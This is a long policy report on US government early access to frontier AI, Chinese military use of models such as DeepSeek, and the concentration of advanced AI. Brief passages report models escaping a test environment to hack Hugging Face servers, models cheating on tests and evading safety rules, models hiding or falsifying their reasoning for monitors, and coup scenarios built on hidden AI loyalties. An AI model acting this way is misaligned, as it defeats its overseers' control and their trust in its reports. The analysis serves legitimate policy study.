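In December 2026 the NSA reportedly tried to influence research as well as releases, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) attributes this to The New York Times. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

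On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. When asked, the NSA did not confirm or deny the request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*), so the evidence for the request is the newspaper's reporting.

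Some secrecy makes sense because replacing a widely used encryption method takes years, and publishing an attack on it before most users have switched would expose their data. But the NSA would also benefit if few others knew about a weakness, because it could read the messages of foreign targets who still relied on the method. Outsiders couldn't tell from a request for a pause which reason mattered more.

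### Why early access could help defenders

An argument for early access is that software repairs take time. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in the software that runs hospitals. An attacker needs only one flaw, while the software's maker has to write and test a patch for each, and every hospital then has to install it. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attacker will often be ready first. A few weeks' head start for the maker and the hospitals could prevent a lot of damage.

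The order also created a clearinghouse, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. Its job is to confirm flaws, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the distribution of patches. Without something like it, early access could reveal many flaws that nobody fixes.

Frazier and Rozenshtein think these benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which they acknowledge include later releases and a chance for officials to favor some companies over others. They also warn that without a settled process, the government will still get access, but through back channels and on terms that change each time. The export controls two and a half weeks later bore out this warning, although the order was already in force by then. In its summary of the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) also welcomes an "early look" that would make the government more aware of security risks.

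All this supports giving trusted partners early access more than it supports giving the government access before them. Microsoft has to patch Windows because the NSA can't. If a company keeps its planned release date, each day that only the government has the model leaves partners one day less to write patches. The government has some reason to go first, since it has its own networks to protect and the NSA's staff are probably better than most companies at judging how dangerous a hacking tool is. They might find that even the partners shouldn't have the model yet. But the order doesn't explain why the government needs 30 days for this.

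### Secret criteria, no appeal and an agency that also attacks

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle, but argues that developers need to be able to predict whether a review will apply to them. Export rules offer a precedent, since for decades the government published the key lengths at which encryption products came under control but kept its methods of assessing them secret. De Mooy wants similar public categories for AI, with the test questions still classified. Keeping the questions secret would make it much harder for a developer to train a model to score just under a published threshold.

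The choice of partners also needs published criteria. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August, and nobody outside the process knows how they qualified. A bank with early access can repair its systems while its competitor waits. The Center for American Progress gives the example of the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that the administration has done anything like this, but the list is secret, which would probably hide it.

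The order provides no way for a developer to appeal a decision and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. It also doesn't specify what happens if officials still object after the 30 days run out. De Mooy proposes that the company should then be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons in writing. Anthropic has similarly asked that the government be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress has created and that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

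The problem with choosing the NSA is harder to fix with better procedures. The agency protects American national security systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and for that it needs unrepaired flaws. A model that finds thousands of flaws helps with both. If the NSA finds one in widely used software during its 30 days, it can report it to the maker, which makes everyone safer, or keep it for spying, which leaves the software's users exposed, including Americans. Government agencies already have a joint process for weighing such choices case by case, but the individual decisions are usually secret, and the order doesn't mention the process.

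Some of the order's provisions could limit this. The NSA helps run the clearinghouse, whose purpose is repair, and access to unreleased models is subject to "use" requirements. Those requirements might forbid the NSA from using a company's model in its own operations, or only from copying the company's technology. The framework presumably specifies which. The access logs would help an investigator find out who had used a model and when, but the leaked summary doesn't mention anyone outside the executive who could read them.

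A civilian agency could run the reviews, which would reduce the conflict of interest. CAISI already has agreements with five major developers and experience with unreleased models. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that it has enough staff, however, because companies had recently released six models in three months. CAISI would still need the NSA's help to judge the most advanced attacks, but it could ask for help on particular questions without giving the NSA the final decision or a month with every model.

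Neither agency's review would catch a model that does harm before its developer submits it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents with its own models. Companies are supposed to submit versions that are nearly ready for release, so the government's 30 days may begin only after the developer's staff have used a model for months.

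## China's AI companies and the People's Liberation Army

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI make some of China's most capable AI models, but none of them appears to have a public contract to supply one to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). But PLA units have asked for DeepSeek's models by name in tenders, and US officials accuse both DeepSeek and Alibaba of helping the PLA. Outsiders have trouble establishing which companies work with the PLA because the Chinese state can require companies to help it in secret, and because these companies publish the weights of many of their models, which the PLA can then run without the companies' permission.

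### The channels of military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology, firms and universities serve the armed forces, and of putting military resources to civilian use. An earlier version dates to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007 and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Officials now use the term less in public, but their goals for the defence sector seem unchanged.

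The Communist Party is at the top of this system. In January 2017 it created a central commission for military-civil fusion, headed by Xi Jinping, to coordinate ministries, provinces and the armed forces. The commission sets priorities but doesn't buy AI models itself.

The PLA buys partly through an online platform where it publishes tenders and awards. Companies bid even for small public contracts because these can lead to others that are open by invitation only. Registered military suppliers also get subsidies and some prestige. Much of military-civil fusion therefore works through ordinary commercial incentives rather than compulsion.

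The state also invests. Two regional governments invested heavily in Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016 by a former fighter aircraft designer. State-backed funds have bought 1% stakes with board seats in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. These "golden shares" seem mainly meant to control online media, but a director can also learn a lot about a company's other work.

Universities are probably the most direct channel from research to weapons. *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (Chin, 2025) describes a January 2024 study in which Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers showed how AI could run automated "kill webs", networks of weapons that adjust to changes during a battle at sea. Six days later, the military announced that the university had won a contract to put the idea into practice.

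### What the law lets the state demand

The last channel is legal duty. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law covers both military and civilian intelligence agencies. Under separate rules from 2021, makers of network products must report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days.

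John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, says Alibaba "has no choice" but to hand over sensitive customer data and software vulnerabilities (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). He points to Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who largely withdrew from public life after criticising financial regulators in 2020.

Moolenaar is probably right that Alibaba would comply if an intelligence agency asked, but that doesn't show whether an agency has asked Alibaba for anything or what the agency received. The intelligence law also explains most military purchases poorly, because a company that doesn't want the work can choose not to bid when the PLA advertises for something like a drone controller.

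Denials are less informative, though, because the duty of secrecy would require a company that had helped an intelligence agency to deny it or stay silent. The best public evidence therefore comes from the army's own documents.

### Who wins the army's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a subset by hand. Their definition of AI is broad and includes drones, simulators and logistics systems.

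In total, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more and sorted them by their self-reported ownership.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total value, where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nontraditional vendors", which report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million |
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410, calculated from their average value | $242.9 million |
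| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million |

The nontraditional vendors, two-thirds of which were less than 15 years old, won a little under half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. Their average contract was worth $170,000, compared with $747,000 for a state-owned company. The army seems to be making many small purchases from new firms while its established suppliers keep the large projects.

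The most successful of the newer vendors was iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and one for a decision-support system. It used to belong to iFlytek, a speech recognition company that the US government placed under export restrictions in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included its own executives. Because of cases like this, the researchers rely on what companies report about themselves and expect many of the "nontraditional" firms to have hidden or informal ties to the state.

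Public notices exclude classified purchases, so the study almost certainly understates what the PLA buys, and it is unclear whether the classified contracts go to the same kinds of supplier. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, and over a quarter of the full set give no price. The published values add up to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny fraction of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

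The study's data ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous. The study is good evidence that the PLA buys AI from private firms, but can't show how far it has since adopted the leading chatbots.

### DeepSeek in tenders and patents

In October 2025, Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek's models, and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen.

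Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a vehicle "powered by" DeepSeek that could carry out combat support by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to attack small, slow aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours.

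Reuters couldn't verify the Xi'an figures or establish whether all the products existed. A patent can cover an idea that may never work, and a tender shows what a unit wants, not what it has. Even if the Xi'an system is as fast as claimed, it would be no use to a commander if it assessed the 10,000 scenarios badly.

ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a People's Liberation Army (PLA) document asking for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents in six months that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. TVB News' *US official* (2025) gives a much higher figure of more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA procurement records. The counts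 probably differ because one tender can mention the company several times and because the searches covered different records and periods.

According to the Jamestown study, the most useful source on who did the work, private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. These companies were integrators, which build systems around somebody else's model. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer company from a coal-mining region that sells machines with Huawei chips and is eligible for classified projects. Its defence business is in hardware and is worth tens of millions of renminbi (a few million dollars).

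PLA experts disagree about how good DeepSeek is. Supporters like its low cost and the fact that it runs on Chinese chips, which would reduce dependence on American suppliers. Sceptics have found that it slows down unpredictably, gives different results when the network is under strain and sometimes recommends reckless tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively. According to the Jamestown Foundation, experts at an army academy thought R1 was too large for small drones and the "more compact" V3 was a better fit. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the two are the same size. Somebody has probably confused the full models with smaller versions, which is a reason to be cautious about other technical claims in this literature.

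According to the same study, police forces are testing DeepSeek for video surveillance but mostly use it to draft documents. The army may well use it for similar everyday tasks that never appear in patents.

### Use without a partnership

A PLA unit or its contractor can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi, run it on a classified network, train it not to refuse requests and add military data. The developer doesn't have to agree and may never find out. A tender that specifies a DeepSeek model is therefore evidence that the PLA wants the model, but not that the company is its partner.

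In 2024, it emerged that PLA-linked researchers had used Meta's Llama model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use at the time, and the company called the use unauthorised. ChatBIT was not taken as proof that Meta was working with the PLA, and PLA use of a Chinese developer's model should not be taken as proof that the developer is doing so either.

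Licences do little to restrict the PLA's use of AI models. DeepSeek's licence for the original V3 forbade military use, but a month later the company released R1 under terms that allow anyone to use it for any purpose. Even a ban would have had little effect on the PLA, since DeepSeek was unlikely to sue the PLA for breaking it.

To show a partnership, an investigator would need evidence that DeepSeek gives the military something it doesn't give everyone, such as a contract, engineers working with a military unit, a special version of a model, access to an unreleased one, or users' data.

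Because the weights are open, the PLA also has no exclusive access to the published models. According to Trivium China (2025), several major American technology companies have used Qwen. Foreign armed forces could run it too, and could search it for weaknesses before facing it in combat. Some PLA analysts worry about this, and list manipulation by adversaries and leaks among the risks of open models. Others can't copy the army's own additions, including its data, its adapted versions and the systems that connect a model to sensors and weapons.

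Computing power also limits what the army can do with a free model. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which the US stopped exporting to China in 2022, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. The applications don't show when the universities bought the Nvidia chips, so the purchases could have been legal.

### What US officials allege

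In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so (Taipei Times, 2025). The official said this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to DeepSeek's models, according to Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China's military, evading export controls*.

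If the allegation is true, this help would make DeepSeek a partner. The official also alleged that DeepSeek passes users' information to China's surveillance apparatus. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says* distinguishes this claim from the general legal duty to provide data on request, because the official said DeepSeek was already sharing the information.

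The State Department repeated the accusation that DeepSeek supports China's military in October 2025. It doesn't appear to have published evidence, perhaps because the evidence is secret. The government is in a position to know, but it was also trying to limit China's access to American chips, and the accusation helped justify that. DeepSeek didn't respond when Reuters asked about military use of its AI.

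In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gives technical support to Chinese military "operations" against American targets. According to TRT World, the memo also alleged that Alibaba gives customers' IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records to the authorities and the PLA. The memo included declassified intelligence, but the newspaper's report didn't specify the capabilities or operations involved, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US, FT reports*. The Financial Times couldn't verify the claims, and Alibaba called them "completely false".

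Neither side has given outsiders much evidence. The memo is also mostly about data and technical support, so even if it were entirely accurate, it wouldn't establish that Alibaba supplies Qwen to the PLA.

| Company | Signs of military use | Evidence that the company itself took part | Its response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A dozen tenders seen by Reuters; patents; a Norinco vehicle | US officials' statements | No reply to Reuters |
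| Alibaba | One tender referring to Qwen | White House memo that the Financial Times couldn't verify | Denied the memo's claims |
| iFlytek Digital | Speech and decision-support systems | 20 contracts that the PLA announced | None known |
| Meta | ChatBIT, based on Llama | None | Called the use unauthorised |

### The Pentagon's list in 2026

The Pentagon publishes a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, under section 1260H of a 2021 law. It released a new version in February 2026 and quickly withdrew it, then published a nearly identical one in June, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026). The June list has 188 entries. The Pentagon added 17 parent companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

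The Pentagon gave a reason for each entry in *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (Federal Register, 2026), the first time it had done so in a list that stayed in force. The reasons are very short. The Pentagon listed Alibaba for an indirect affiliation with the commission that supervises state-owned companies, and as a contributor to military-civil fusion because of an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The entries for Baidu and the image recognition company SenseTime are almost identical to Alibaba's. Tencent's is a single sentence about an indirect affiliation with the PLA. The Pentagon doesn't explain what these affiliations consist of.

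MIIT regulates China's telecommunications and software industries, so a large technology company could hardly avoid dealing with it. The affiliation may go beyond ordinary regulation, but the public can't tell. Alibaba's entry also doesn't mention the PLA, even though the Financial Times had reported on the memo seven months earlier. The government may be protecting its intelligence sources, or the Pentagon may have chosen a reason that would be easier to defend in court.

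Other entries are better supported by evidence. The drone maker JOUAV is listed partly for a direct affiliation with the PLA, and McFaul and colleagues found that it had won 12 of the PLA's AI-related contracts.

Three leading developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, aren't on the Pentagon's list. This is weak evidence that they have no military ties, since the list covers only companies that the Pentagon considers to be operating in the United States. The Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on a separate list in January 2025, restricting exports to it for helping to modernise China's military.

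Being on the Pentagon's list initially affected a company's reputation, but Congress has since attached penalties, including limits on Pentagon purchases and a ban on Pentagon contracts with any firm whose lobbyists also work for a listed company. The listing doesn't make it illegal to deal with the company.

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in June, arguing that its listing had "no basis in fact or law" and that the Pentagon had not followed a fair process (Tang, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026). The company told a state-run newspaper that it was not part of any military-civil fusion strategy (Global Times, *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). On 26 October, a federal judge in California blocked the lobbying ban as it applied to Alibaba (Morningstar, *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge*, 2026). The court will decide separately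 whether Alibaba stays on the list.

### Less fused than the name suggests

The procurement data only partly supports the idea, implied by the word "fusion", that the PLA can use any Chinese company's technology at will. Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutes with long-standing defence ties. McFaul and colleagues conclude that newer firms still face high barriers and that state-owned companies remain shielded from competition, especially for major weapons. Sichuan Tengden, which sold a combat drone to the PLA's missile force, was one of the first companies outside the state sector known to have supplied a complete weapon system.

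Newer vendors won about 61% of the contracts they are known to have bid for, almost the same share as state-owned companies, although the notices list only the three strongest bids. Jamestown thinks private firms did well with DeepSeek because they react faster than state-owned ones. But McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether fusion policy caused the increase in private suppliers, because China's technology industry grew enormously over the same period and some of its companies would have looked for military customers anyway.

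DeepSeek may be the best-known civilian AI in the PLA's tenders, but it is an awkward example of the policy because public evidence suggests the PLA downloaded it like everyone else.

### Three differences from the United States

No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused the PLA, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Chinese companies can quietly avoid military work, and some have publicly promised to. In 2022 the robot maker Unitree signed a pledge with several Western companies not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. State media have since released images of armed Unitree robot dogs in PLA drills, according to Reuters. The army could have bought and modified them without Unitree's help, as it can with an open model. Unitree didn't answer Reuters' questions about its work with the PLA. Publicly complaining about the army would be far riskier for the company than signing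 the pledge was.

American judges have ruled against the Pentagon, for Anthropic in one of its two cases and for Alibaba on the lobbying ban. In China, the law keeps acts of state in national defence out of the administrative courts, and the Communist Party controls the judiciary. A Chinese supplier might be able to sue over an unpaid bill, but it would have little hope of getting a judge to block an order to assist the army.

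China and the United States give the public similar access to their military AI contracts. Outside researchers have been able to collect thousands of the PLA's contract notices, which usually name the winner and often give the price, while the main US spending website leaves out the Pentagon's AI agreements. The countries differ more in whether people can challenge what officials withhold. American journalists were able to sue for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained some of the text. China's disclosure rules don't cover the army, so its citizens can read only what the PLA decides to post.

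## Do these channels concentrate the most capable AI in security agencies?

The PLA's known uses of DeepSeek involve models that anyone can download. The best American models are closed, and the US government has contracts for them, early access to some, and influence over when others come out. US security agencies are therefore more likely than Chinese ones to end up with exclusive access to AI much more capable than what others can use.

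### The case for worrying

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the best-known argument about this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They note that power has always depended on other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, leak or strike, the dictator falls. AI that could do all their work would remove this limit on power.

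A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey one person rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty, which later models might inherit if the company used that model to build them. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself.

Suppose only a president's staff had AI that beat the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could use it to find gaps in constitutional limits, write propaganda and design weapons without a team of engineers who might talk to the press. They might also hack the autonomous weapons of commanders who opposed them. They wouldn't have to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out. People with weaker AI would have trouble detecting a hidden loyalty in the staff's systems, or even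 working out what the staff were doing.

The most capable AI could start to concentrate in security agencies without anyone planning a coup. An agency could restrict a model because hackers would misuse it, and later replace analysts with it to save money. Each decision might be reasonable on its own, but a later president would inherit a very capable system, with few staff who could object and hardly anyone outside the agency who understood it.

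Davidson has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years at about 10%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This estimate is a personal judgment and covers coups by company leaders as well as officials, so the figure for security agencies alone would be lower.

### Objections and later work

The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts, but models have reached that level only in some fields. Mills (2026) says in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. There is much less public evidence about models' abilities in strategy or weapons design.

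80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a later and broader account, includes several arguments against its own position. Important abilities, such as persuasion, may level off. Using AI to improve AI may speed up progress only a little, in which case no developer would get far ahead. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and people now in power would fight to keep it. A would-be dictator might also be afraid to rely on AI that could turn on its user. That fear would be reasonable now, since Mills' sources say the strongest unreleased models have been hard to control in tests. But somebody reckless enough to attempt a coup might accept the risk.

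Another objection is that concentrating AI may not lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Spreading powerful AI widely can also be dangerous. 80,000 Hours accepts that fewer people could misuse AI to make biological weapons if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities.

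More government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company's leaders to seize power, but it could make it easier for officials to do so. The review process in Executive Order 14409 involves this trade-off, because examining a model before release requires giving the government access before most other people.

Hadshar has since emphasised gradual changes more than deliberate seizures of power. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Hadshar favoured making sure that several branches of government have the best AI systems. 80,000 Hours similarly proposes sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors, when it isn't. If they are right, whether the NSA has a powerful model matters less than whether other public bodies have it too.

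Four things determine how concentrated access is, and outsiders can check each of them at least partly:

- how early agencies get a model;
- how much better it is than what others can use;
- how many other bodies have it, and which ones;
- how many suppliers could provide something as good.

### What 30 days are worth

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If an agency got every new model 30 days before the public, its average lead would be 14 × 30/365, or about 1.2 points. Six months of early access would give it a lead of about 7 points. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored almost 9 points more than GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier.

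| Lead over the public | Length | Value at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations approved for GPT-5.6 | 13 days | 0.5 points |
| The government, if it had a model for the order's full 30 days and the public got it straight afterwards | 30 days | 1.2 points |
| Organisations with Mythos, until Fable 5 came out | About two months | 2.3 points |
| A hypothetical six-month lead | Six months | 7 points |

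The actual advantage would vary around these averages, because progress comes in steps. According to Epoch AI's data, developers broke the record 12 times between September 2024 and June 2026, by about 2.2 points on average. With 30 days' early access to each of those models, an agency would have been about 2 points ahead of the public for a little over half the time and level with it for the rest.

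Some new models raise the record by more than average. GPT-5.5 Pro beat the previous record by 3.2 points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. That is about 6 points above the earlier trend line, or five months of progress at the usual rate. An agency that happened to get a model like that early would gain more from early access than the average suggests.

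Epoch AI's scores are too uncertain to reliably rank two models that are 1.2 points apart. Its score for Fable 5, for example, is 162.5, with a 90% range from 159.3 to 165.8.

A short lead would matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth is faster than exponential, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger over time, even when everyone follows the same growth path. Under exponential growth, a one-month lead is always worth the same percentage, which is about 6% if output doubles every year.

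If output were proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a future date, it would grow faster than any exponential as T got close. A leader with a one-month head start would produce 11% more than its follower ten months before T, and twice as much two months before T. The formula can't hold right up to T, because output would become infinite. But if growth is anything like this, a 30-day rule that is nearly harmless today could give the government a large advantage in a few years.

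### What the index can't show

The index can't show which kind of growth AI is following, because its scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a website that charts the data, Epoch chose the scores of two models, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, and the rest of the scale follows from them. Differences between scores are therefore meaningful but ratios aren't, so a score of 174 doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 is 16% better than GPT-5. Epoch also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, more than the score difference that the 30-day lead represents.

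The index also averages over many skills, so a model could score just one point higher and still be the first that can break into a particular kind of system. That ability might matter more to an intelligence agency than the rest of the improvement.

General capability measures also don't capture the difference between a restricted model and a public one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can sell it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The two would presumably get similar scores on most benchmarks, but someone who wanted to attack a network would much prefer Mythos. Military versions that refuse less are similar. An agency can gain an advantage from a model with fewer limits even if that model is no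 more capable, and this is probably a larger advantage for agencies now than access to more capable models.

High index scores are also a weaker guide to useful work than one might expect. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. A security agency that tried to replace its analysts with these models would probably have similar problems, though it might accept worse work to get far more of it.

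The index has two further gaps that matter for exclusive access. It doesn't measure how many copies of a model someone can run, and a thousand copies can search far more code for flaws than one. It also covers only models that Epoch AI can get results for, and its September 2026 data has no scores for Mythos or for models that companies have kept to themselves.

### Tools at work and at home

The public can buy very good AI. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which set the November record, for $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

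Open-weight models, which agencies can't keep from anyone, are not far behind the best closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Conversions between months and points are only rough, since 8 points would be almost seven months of progress on the long-run trend.

The lag is similar or slightly longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the British institute's estimate of four to seven months. In a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart and colleagues. It worked backwards from repairs that hadn't yet reached users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Still,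 a hacking ability that only the NSA has today will probably be free to download in well under a year, if open-weight developers keep up.

Ordinary Pentagon staff seem to have worse tools than the public. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression and may not be typical. The official also complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, but Vincent's article includes a Navy photograph from July 2026 of the portal's staff training sailors to build them. Another official was much keener, and refused to look at any work that the team hadn't run through AI at least once.

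Engineers can add the missing connections to email and other software, so the Pentagon's disadvantage may not last. Old models on classified networks are a more persistent problem. A user whose model is three months behind the public's loses 3.5 points, about three times what the 30-day rule gains for its beneficiaries.

Only a few employees can use a model during the 30 days, so they are probably not the same people who get it late. A small team at the NSA could be a month ahead of the public while most of the Pentagon was months behind. The lag across the Pentagon as a whole is evidence against concentration. But a small team with the best AI and little supervision is close to what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, so the average lag among three million Pentagon staff is not very reassuring.

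### Who else has access

Many organisations besides the NSA had access to Mythos, including private companies that could use it to check their own networks. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that about 40 organisations had the model in spring 2026 and that the NSA's British counterparts had access through the AI Security Institute. One source said that others in the Pentagon were also using it.

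Anthropic named only 12 of the 40 organisations with access to Mythos, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the others worked for Congress or the courts. The NSA was not among the 12. Anthropic has since widened access with the 5.2 models by expanding the programmes through which organisations can apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research. A congressional office that wanted to check how the NSA used the model might not qualify, because it would not be doing either kind of work.

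The GSA's one-dollar deal of August 2025 offered Claude to Congress and the courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls the product "Claude Gov", but it was probably using the name loosely, because the deal didn't cover the model that runs on classified networks.

It is also unclear how many congressional offices or courts took up the offer, what they used Claude for or whether they still have it. The GSA, which is part of the executive branch, suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI platform in February 2026. Congress can buy commercial AI without the GSA's help, so it could have Fable 5.2. But there is no public sign that Congress has access to unreleased models or its own version with fewer refusals, and the executive branch seems to be ahead on both.

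### Eight suppliers, but two at the front

The Pentagon's eight suppliers for classified networks suggest plenty of competition. Some of them sell chips or cloud services, though, and the rest don't have equally good models. The best scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data were:

| Developer | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
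| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 |

Google and xAI were 5 to 6 points, or about five months, behind the leader. The choice of supplier therefore made four or five times as much difference as 30 days' early access. Even with a month's head start, an agency that used only Grok would have had a less capable model than a member of the public who paid for Claude. Grok may still suit some jobs better, since Emil Michael says Maven users find it much faster.

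The Pentagon gave up one of the two leading suppliers when it excluded Anthropic. It lost very little capability, because OpenAI was less than a point behind Anthropic, but it now has only one leading supplier. If OpenAI fell behind or withdrew, the Pentagon would have to use models that were effectively some months older. Michael's argument against relying on a single model also applies here.

Competition has also kept the best AI from being concentrated in government. A company that sold its leading model only to the government would lose most of its customers to a rival that sold to everyone. This holds as long as at least two companies near the frontier want to release their models, which became less certain in late 2026.

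### Models that never leave the companies

The largest known gap in access is between AI companies and everyone else. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The companies were debating whether to use future frontier models only internally, and some insiders wanted to stop training new models.

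The sources gave two technical reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and models get better at cheating as they become more capable, including by getting round safety rules. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model wrote before answering, but the newest models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false version for the people monitoring them.

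Mills' sources are anonymous, and those who want their employers to slow down have a reason to make the models sound frightening. But the companies' replies didn't contradict them. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when it was costly. The mathematical results are also hard to explain unless the internal models are very good.

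Neither company has published a score for these models, so outsiders can't calculate the lead. A six-month lead would be worth about 7 points, six times the lead the government gets under the executive order. Company staff also have the weights, the computing power to run many copies and the ability to remove safeguards, and they may use a model for months before officials see it.

On present evidence, then, the companies have the greatest exclusive access to the most capable AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think company leaders are the people most likely to give models hidden loyalties, because they control the training. In Mills' account, several employees already felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

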